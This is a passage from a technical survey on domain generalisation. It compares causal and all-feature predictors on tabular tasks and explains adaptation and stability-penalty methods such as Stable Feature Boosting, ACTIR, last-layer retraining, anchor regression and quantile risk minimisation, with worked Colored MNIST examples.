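Another kind of test uses people's knowledge of causes instead of a penalty. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The columns have recognisable meanings, such as age or education, so the researchers could consult existing research about what causes what.

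They classified each task's features by how they relate to the label. *Causal* features almost certainly influence the label, and it is hard to argue that the label influences them. *Arguably causal* features include the causal ones and any others that plausibly influence the label, even if the label may also influence them. *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the label. For diabetes, education is causal, obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also increase weight, and high blood pressure is anti-causal.

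The researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main results, using many kinds of model for each set of features. They tuned the models on held-out data from the training environments, then measured accuracy in those environments and in new ones. Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments in all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error. The larger set of arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as the strictly causal set in every task.

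This result alone is not surprising, because a model with very few features may do badly on any data. For predicting deaths in hospital, the researchers classed only five of the 7,491 features as causal. In seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

The drop in accuracy between familiar and new environments is a better test of stability, and causal features had no advantage there either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only causal ones. Causal features had the smaller drop only when predicting hospital deaths, where the model predicted the most common outcome every time. In 15 of the 16 tasks, there was no clear difference in the drop between using all features and using only the arguably causal ones.

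In all five tasks that had anti-causal features (effects of the label), adding them to the causal or arguably causal features also improved accuracy in new environments. Alone, the anti-causal features were about as accurate in familiar environments as always predicting the same label, and in two tasks they failed badly in new environments.

The study also tested IRM, REx and three other methods motivated by causality on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. In three tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models trained on the causal or arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such methods may have found a similar set of features or had little predictive power.

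Mistakes in classifying individual features do not seem to explain the results. To check, the researchers trained another 468,000 models, including some on 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of the subsets outperformed the full set. The exception was in a task predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where accuracy in new environments improved when the model was trained without the feature recording which skill the question tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the exception does not favour causal features.

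Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, which guarantees the best worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large, but they doubt that its assumptions hold for data like these. They also suggest a reason why using all the features works. If each environment is a positive reweighting of the others, the most accurate classifier in one is the most accurate in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but can fail if they also depend on the label. For example, the environments of the two-bit model with β = 0.1 and β = 0.9 contain the same combinations of shape, colour and label in different proportions, but the best classifier follows colour in one and reverses it in the other.

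### Replies and later work

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that many of the study's supposedly causal features were not stable. They looked at how much each feature's relation to the label changed between environments in three of the tasks with the largest gaps. The relation changed most for many of the features classed as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income-prediction task, and hardly changed for many other features. The classification may have been wrong, or hidden variables may have influenced both the features and the label.

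This reply defends the theory but offers little help in choosing features. If experts who consult the research literature cannot tell which features are stable, a causal diagram is a poor guide to what a model should drop. The reply also distinguishes causal features from stable ones. This distinction is useful for judging IRM, because IRM's constraint selects for stability and does not use expert opinions about causes.

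Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r contains the other features and s sets how strongly those features are related to y. They trained with s = 1. If s stayed at 1, using all the features gave better predictions, but if s changed to −1, using x alone was better.

Suppose the features in r average zero and are independent of x, and let V be the variance they contribute to y in training. At test, a model that uses all the features has an extra squared error of (1 − s)²V, and a model that uses x alone has one of s²V. These are equal at s = ½, so dropping r reduces test error once its relation to y falls below half its original strength, even if the relation never reverses.

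*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the success of all-feature models to hidden confounding, in which an unobserved variable influences both the features and the label. Suppose Y = X in one environment, where X is close to 0, and Y = X − 20 in another, where X is close to 10. Y increases with X within each environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. In a simulation of this kind, IRM, REx, worst-group training and ordinary regression all learned the wrong direction. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions, although that feature did not cause Y.

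They conclude that invariance alone is not enough, and that a model sometimes has to learn relations specific to each environment. Their theory measures success by *mutual information*, which is how much a prediction reveals about the label. This measure is lenient towards harmful reversals, because a yes-or-no predictor that is always wrong reveals as much about the label as one that is always right. The colour rule, for example, is equally informative at β = 0.1 and β = 0.9, although its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

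A later presentation of the work, *When Shifts Happen*, reports accuracies on the feature sets from Nastl and Hardt. With all features, IRM reached 71.2% in familiar environments and 64.9% in new ones. An ordinary neural network reached 83.6% and 73.3%, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 85.2% and 77.0%. Because IRM did worse in both settings, it would be less accurate than either alternative on any mix of familiar and new environments. Its low accuracy in familiar environments suggests that it missed much of the useful signal as well as dropping unstable features. The ordinary network did slightly better in new environments, at 73.8%, when it used only the arguably causal features.

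### Which shifts justify the cost

Giving up accuracy for invariance makes most sense when the unstable feature strongly predicts the label in training, the stable features leave the label quite uncertain, and the correlation is likely to weaken greatly or reverse. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found this pattern in medical data with artificially added correlations. Methods designed to generalise to new environments beat ERM by a significant margin only when the correlation was extreme and reversed at test. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained without the added correlation.

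*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that an unstable signal is easier to remove when it has few dimensions and changes strongly, as colour does in Colored MNIST. The subtle, high-dimensional changes in DomainBed's photographs and drawings are harder to remove, and they may do less harm. More data can also reduce the benefit of removal. In one of the paper's Colored MNIST experiments, IRM's lead over ERM fell from 3 points with 500 training examples to 1 point with 2,000.

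Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for harmful shifts where natural interventions occur, such as a pandemic, which can change many correlations at once. A hospital model trained on people who sought treatment in ordinary times could then be used on very different patients. By contrast, a new camera or drawing style alone gives little reason to give up accuracy for invariance.

Overall accuracy is not always the right measure of the cost. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the university's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, describes chest X-ray models that improved overall but did worse for patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest. If errors in such a group do more harm, the break-even falls. With errors in reversed cases counting k times as much as others, it becomes

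cost / (cost + k × gain).

For the news articles selected by length, counting those errors five times as much would lower the break-even from 36% to about 10%.

A user can measure the loss in accuracy before deployment by training with and without the unstable features and comparing the results on held-out data from the training environments. The gain is harder to measure because doing so requires labelled examples in which the correlation fails. Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can collect or construct such examples, as the researchers did with actor names. Without them, the user has to choose by estimating how often the correlation will fail and how much harm the errors would do.

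## Can unstable features be kept without becoming a risk?

When the link between colour and label reverses in Colored MNIST, a predictor based on shape alone is right 75% of the time, but one adjusted for the reversal could reach 90%. Researchers have tried to recover this lost signal in two ways. The model can keep the unstable features and learn how to use them in each new environment, or it can limit its reliance on each feature according to how much that feature's relation to the label varied in training.

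### Relearning the colour link without labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* takes the first approach with a method called Stable Feature Boosting, which needs no labels from the new environment. During training, it divides a network's features into two sets. A stability penalty, usually IRM's, acts on the first set, and another penalty encourages the two sets to be independent of each other within each label. In a new environment, the method collects a batch of unlabelled examples and adapts in five steps:

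1. Use the stable predictor to give each example a probability of having label 1. These probabilities serve as *pseudo-labels*.
2. Calculate how often a label drawn at random from these probabilities would be correct, separately for each true class.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct its output for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
5. Add the stable and the corrected unstable predictions as log-odds, and subtract the log-odds of the overall share of label 1.

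The third step leaves out the stable features because they already predict the pseudo-labels perfectly. A classifier that could use both sets would learn to ignore colour.

For the correction, let Ŷ be a label drawn from the pseudo-label probabilities, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be the chances that it is correct when the true label is 0 or 1. Then

P(Y = 1 | colour) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | colour) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

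Suppose shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and only 10% of red images now have label 1, although red used to indicate that label. The stable predictor outputs 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the shape. For an image with true label 1, a pseudo-label drawn from this output is correct with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the same is true for label 0. The average pseudo-label among red images is therefore 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.4. The correction turns this into (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.1, which is the true share of red images with label 1.

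For a red image whose shape points to label 1, shape contributes log-odds of 1.10 and colour contributes −2.20. The total is −1.10, which gives a probability of 0.25 for label 1. The combined predictor follows the reversed colour and reaches 90% accuracy. Without the correction, colour would contribute only −0.41, so shape would decide every prediction and accuracy would stay at 75%.

The error rates needed for the correction come from the stable predictor's probabilities. If the predictor is well calibrated, ε₁ equals the average of its squared probabilities divided by its average probability. In the example, this is 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625.

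### How a weak teacher can train a better student

Pseudo-labels with many errors can still produce a classifier that is right 90% of the time because, for a given true label, the errors are equally common in red and green images. The errors make the difference between the colours look smaller but do not change its direction. The true share of label 1 is 10% among red images and 90% among green ones, while the average pseudo-labels are 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing the difference between these averages, 0.2, by ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, which is 0.25 here, restores the true difference of 0.8.

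This works with any stable predictor that does better than chance, but a weaker one needs more data. In this example, the method needs about nine times as many unlabelled images as it would labelled ones to estimate the colour link equally precisely. The researchers prove that with enough unlabelled data, the combined predictor approaches the best possible one for the new environment, under three conditions:

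- The stable features have the same relation to the label there as in training.
- They are informative about the label there.
- The stable and unstable features are independent given the label and the environment.

On Colored MNIST, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled test data. The next table shows how accuracy varied with the strength of the link between colour and label. The fourth column gives results for an IRM network that retrained all its layers on its own predictions, without separating the features or correcting for errors.

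| Colour agrees with label | ERM | IRM | IRM with self-training | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 34.7% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

Most of the gain at the two extremes comes from having a stable starting point, since simple self-training did nearly as well there. The full method, Stable Feature Boosting, helps most in the middle, where colour only weakly predicts the label. It lost less than one point there, compared with about six for self-training. Self-training from an ERM network lowered accuracy in the last row from 16.4% to 9.9%.

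No value of λ in IRMv1 could produce the last column, because a user sets λ before seeing the new environment and the trained model then relies on colour to the same degree and in the same direction everywhere. Stable Feature Boosting still depends on λ because it needs a good stable predictor. When a calibration penalty replaced IRM's, the stable predictor reached 67.0% and adaptation raised this to only 77.0%. The researchers also used labelled test data to choose the training settings, as most studies of Colored MNIST do.

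The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, adaptation added between 2.1 and 2.9 points in each style of image. Average accuracy was 81.2%, against 78.0% for ERM. On Camelyon17, where the task is detecting tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, ERM and IRM both reached 90.2% and Stable Feature Boosting 90.3%. The researchers expect an improvement only where enforcing stability already helps, and it did not help on Camelyon17.

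### What happens when the conditions fail

Without independence, unlabelled data may not be enough to determine how to use the unstable features. Suppose that the stable and unstable features are two separate coin flips. In one world, the label is 1 only when both coins show heads. In another, it is 1 only when the stable coin shows heads and the unstable coin shows tails. The unlabelled data and the relation between the stable coin and the label are the same in both worlds, so no method could tell from them which way to use the unstable coin.

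The correction can then reduce accuracy, as a variant of Colored MNIST shows. In this variant, colour matches the digit's shape 90% of the time instead of depending on the label. Red images have label 1 in 70% of cases, and their average pseudo-label is also 0.7. The correction turns this accurate figure into 1.3, which the algorithm caps at 1. The combined predictor therefore assigns probability 1 to label 1 for every red image, and is wrong about 30% of them. Its accuracy falls from 75% to 70% because the method counts the evidence from shape twice, once directly and once through colour.

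The researchers argue informally that the correction usually helps even without independence, and report a test that seems to support this. In binary data where the stable input directly influenced the unstable one, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. But a network can undo the dependence in these data, because the unstable input is the exclusive-or of the stable input and a noisy copy of the label (1 when the two differ). Taking the exclusive-or of the unstable and stable inputs recovers the noisy copy, which satisfies the independence condition exactly. The test is therefore weak evidence about cases where no such feature exists.

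The method is also sensitive to changes in the stable feature. Suppose that shape is right only 65% of the time in the new environment, but the model still uses 75%. The corrected probability for red images is 0.26 instead of 0.10. This makes the evidence from colour just weak enough for shape to outweigh it, so the combined accuracy is 65%, although reversed colour alone would give 90%. A user without labels would have no direct way to notice this error.

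### Adapting with a few labels

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, also separate stable from unstable features, but use labels from the new environment to adapt. Their method, ACTIR, is for problems where the label causes the input. In environment e, the predictor's log-odds are

g(x) + Mᵉh(x),

where g is the stable part, h contains the unstable features, and Mᵉ is a set of weights that can differ between environments. Training encourages g to be uncorrelated with the unstable part within each label. It also penalises the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to its own weights, an idea borrowed from IRMv1. In IRMv1, this kind of penalty pushes the environments towards one shared classifier, but in ACTIR it helps each environment to find its own.

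Jiang and Veitch trained on coloured digits where colour matched the label 95% and 70% of the time, then tested where it matched 10%. They adapted each network by adjusting its last layer on ten labelled examples. Their comparison included MAML, which trains networks to adapt quickly and does not look for stable features.

| Method | Before adaptation | After ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.2% | 27.3% |
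| IRM | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| MAML | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| ACTIR | 70.3% | 85.3% |

IRM gained almost nothing from the labels, as one would expect if its features no longer contained much information about colour. Accuracy before adaptation does not reveal this drawback of invariance. MAML adapted well but would have been dangerous to use before the labels arrived. Jiang and Veitch chose the settings on an environment where colour matched only 20% of the time, so the settings already partly accounted for the reversal.

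ACTIR did worse than IRM on the exclusive-or data, with 43.5% accuracy before adaptation and 64.2% after ten labels, compared with 69.6% for IRM. On Camelyon17, Jiang and Veitch report 77.7% for ACTIR and 70.8% for ERM, but tuning may explain the gap. In the later Stable Feature Boosting experiments, a lower learning rate and earlier stopping raised ERM's accuracy to about 90%. Nobody has shown whether the same changes would help ACTIR as much on Camelyon17.

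### Retraining only the last layer

A simpler approach starts from an ordinary ERM network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that such networks often learn the stable features well but give them too little weight in the final layer. They trained a network on Waterbirds images where the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the original test backgrounds and 93.7% when they replaced those backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. Even when the background matched the type of bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with the original test backgrounds and 94% with grey ones.

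Pretraining on ordinary photographs may explain why the Waterbirds networks recognised birds so well, but Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern without it. They joined two pictures into one image, with an easy spurious digit at the top and a harder stable object at the bottom. When the digit matched the label in all training images, the network got every example in the worst group wrong. A new linear classifier trained on the network's features could still recover the stable object accurately in two of the three versions, but not in the hardest, which used photographs of cars and trucks.

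Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the ERM network and retrains only its last layer, using a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. In IRM's terms, it keeps Φ fixed and changes only w. This takes much less compute than IRMv1 and avoids its optimisation problems, but someone has to know the spurious feature and collect balanced examples.

How the retrained layer uses colour depends on the data it is retrained on. In the two-bit model, balanced data make colour useless, so the best classifier gives it no weight. Labelled data from the reversed environment would instead teach the classifier to reverse its use of colour. Kirichenko and colleagues mention that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski obtained strong results by retraining the last layer on the target environment. Yahia and colleagues tried a practical version of the same idea by retraining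 on new wells, and it did at least as well as IRM on each one.

Ten labels were not enough for the ERM network in Jiang and Veitch's experiments, perhaps because twenty small updates could not undo its large weights on colour. Useful information can also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers and reported significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

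### Charging each variable for its instability

When no data from the new environment are available, a model has to decide in advance how far to trust an unstable feature. In the paper that proves the search for invariant variables NP-hard, Gu and colleagues (2025) also propose a linear regression that makes this decision separately for each variable. It minimises

½ · (average squared error) + γ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|,

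where βⱼ is the coefficient on variable j and wⱼ is a charge for using it. In the simplest version, the charge measures how much the best prediction from that variable alone differs between environments. It is the root mean square difference between each environment's best prediction and the best prediction for the pooled data.

Their example has one cause of Y, X₁, and two effects, X₂ and X₃. All three inputs have variance 1. In the first environment, each effect equals ⅔Y plus noise, while in the second, X₂ equals ½Y plus noise and X₃ equals ¼Y plus noise. The cause has the same relation to Y in both environments, so its charge is 0. The charges are 1/6 for X₂ and 5/12 for X₃. (The paper prints 1/4 for X₃, which does not match its equations.)

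The table shows the solutions these penalties produce. The last two columns give the squared error in two new environments, one where both effects are half as strong as in the second training environment and one where they have the opposite sign.

| γ | Coefficients on X₁, X₂, X₃ | Training error | Effects halved | Effects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43, 0.75, 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.30 | 3.49 |
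| 1 | 0.63, 0.63, 0 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.38, 0 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| 3.5 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The path runs from pooled least squares to the causal rule, dropping X₃ first because it varied more. If the effects weaken without reversing, the compromise at γ = 2 is better than either pooled least squares or the causal rule.

The parameter γ is easier to interpret than λ in IRMv1. For each γ, the solution minimises the worst-case error, relative to always predicting 0, when every variable's covariance with Y can shift by up to γwⱼ from its pooled value. In this example, wⱼ is the typical distance between that covariance and its average in training, so γ = 2 allows for shifts twice as large as the typical one in training.

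The weighted penalty is convex, so each γ has exactly one solution, which changes gradually as γ changes. With IRMv1, raising λ can make the solution drop suddenly to zero or rely more on colour, as in the two-bit counterexample. A finite γ can remove an unstable variable completely, whereas IRMv1 leaves some weight on it. Both penalties weaken when environments are similar. If the difference between two environments shrinks by a factor of ten, the weighted penalty also falls by a factor of ten, while IRMv1's squared derivatives fall by a factor of about a hundred.

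The simplest per-variable penalties can wrongly apply to stable variables that are correlated with each other. If the correlation between two causes changes, the best prediction from either one alone changes too, so the method penalises both. A more general version considers every set of up to k variables that includes the given variable, and bases the penalty on the smallest variation among them. A larger k handles more cases but takes more computation, which grows exponentially if k has to increase with the number of stable variables. An unstable variable can also go unpenalised by coincidence, like the effect in the earlier example whose best coefficient was 0.4 in both environments.

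Gu and colleagues tested the method with k = 2 on share prices and climate records. For shares, they trained on two periods of 100 days and measured R², the fraction of variance explained, in the worst of four later periods. A negative value means that a model did worse than predicting 0. For the property company American Tower, their method scored 0.13, while lasso, which penalises all coefficients equally, scored −0.20. For Simon Property Group, their method scored 0.05 and lasso −0.02. For climate, they trained on data from 1950 and 2000 and tested on 2020. Their method's errors were 2% to 4% lower than lasso's on four measurements, but for air temperature the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

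In these tests, γ was chosen on a later validation period, which is realistic for forecasting. The tests did not include IRMv1, so they do not show which of the two penalties gives the better compromise. The method also needs meaningful variables, so it cannot be applied directly to pixels.

### Shifted averages and the probability of success

Anchor regression, published by Rothenhäusler and colleagues in 2021, is another linear method with an adjustable degree of stability. It uses an outside variable, the *anchor*, to describe where the data came from. If the anchor is simply the environment, the method minimises

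(average squared error after subtracting each environment's mean error) + γ · (average squared mean error).

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ pushes the mean error in every environment towards zero, which protects against shifts in the variables' averages, such as those caused by a sensor that reads too high in one hospital. Gu and colleagues compare the method's assumptions to those of instrumental variable regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects from outside sources of variation.

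This penalty responds to a different kind of instability than IRMv1's does. In the two-bit model, labels, shapes and colours are balanced in every environment, so any weighted sum of shape and colour has a mean error of zero. Anchor regression then gives the same answer as ERM for every γ, however much the colour link varies. The share-price test has the same limitation, because Gu and colleagues set all averages to zero within each period. For that test, they report anchor regression and lasso as a single result. In the climate test, the two methods differed by less than 1%.

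*Quantile risk minimisation* replaces the degree of stability with a probability. It treats environments as random draws from a distribution, and the user chooses a probability α, such as 0.9. The method then seeks the predictor with the lowest t such that the risk in a new environment is at most t with probability α. Robey (2024) devotes a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* to this approach, under the title of probable domain generalisation.

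Suppose that colour is wrong 15% of the time in nine environments out of ten and 90% of the time in the tenth, while shape is wrong 25% of the time in all of them. With α = 0.9, the method prefers the colour rule because its error is 15% with the required probability. With α = 0.95, the method must also account for the tenth environment, so the colour rule's value of t rises to 90% and the method switches to shape. Minimising the average error would favour colour, which averages 22.5%. α is a probability that users can discuss with people who know the application, whereas λ has no such interpretation.

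Two training environments are too few to show how often a reversal occurs, so any estimate of its probability depends on assumptions about environments that nobody has observed. In the Colored MNIST experiments in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, quantile risk minimisation reached 71.4% accuracy, slightly above IRM's 69.7%. But the researchers tried values of α from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and chose among them using test data. Even the smallest of these values implies a failure probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴³. No one could estimate a probability that small from two environments, so α was a tuning parameter in that experiment, much like λ.
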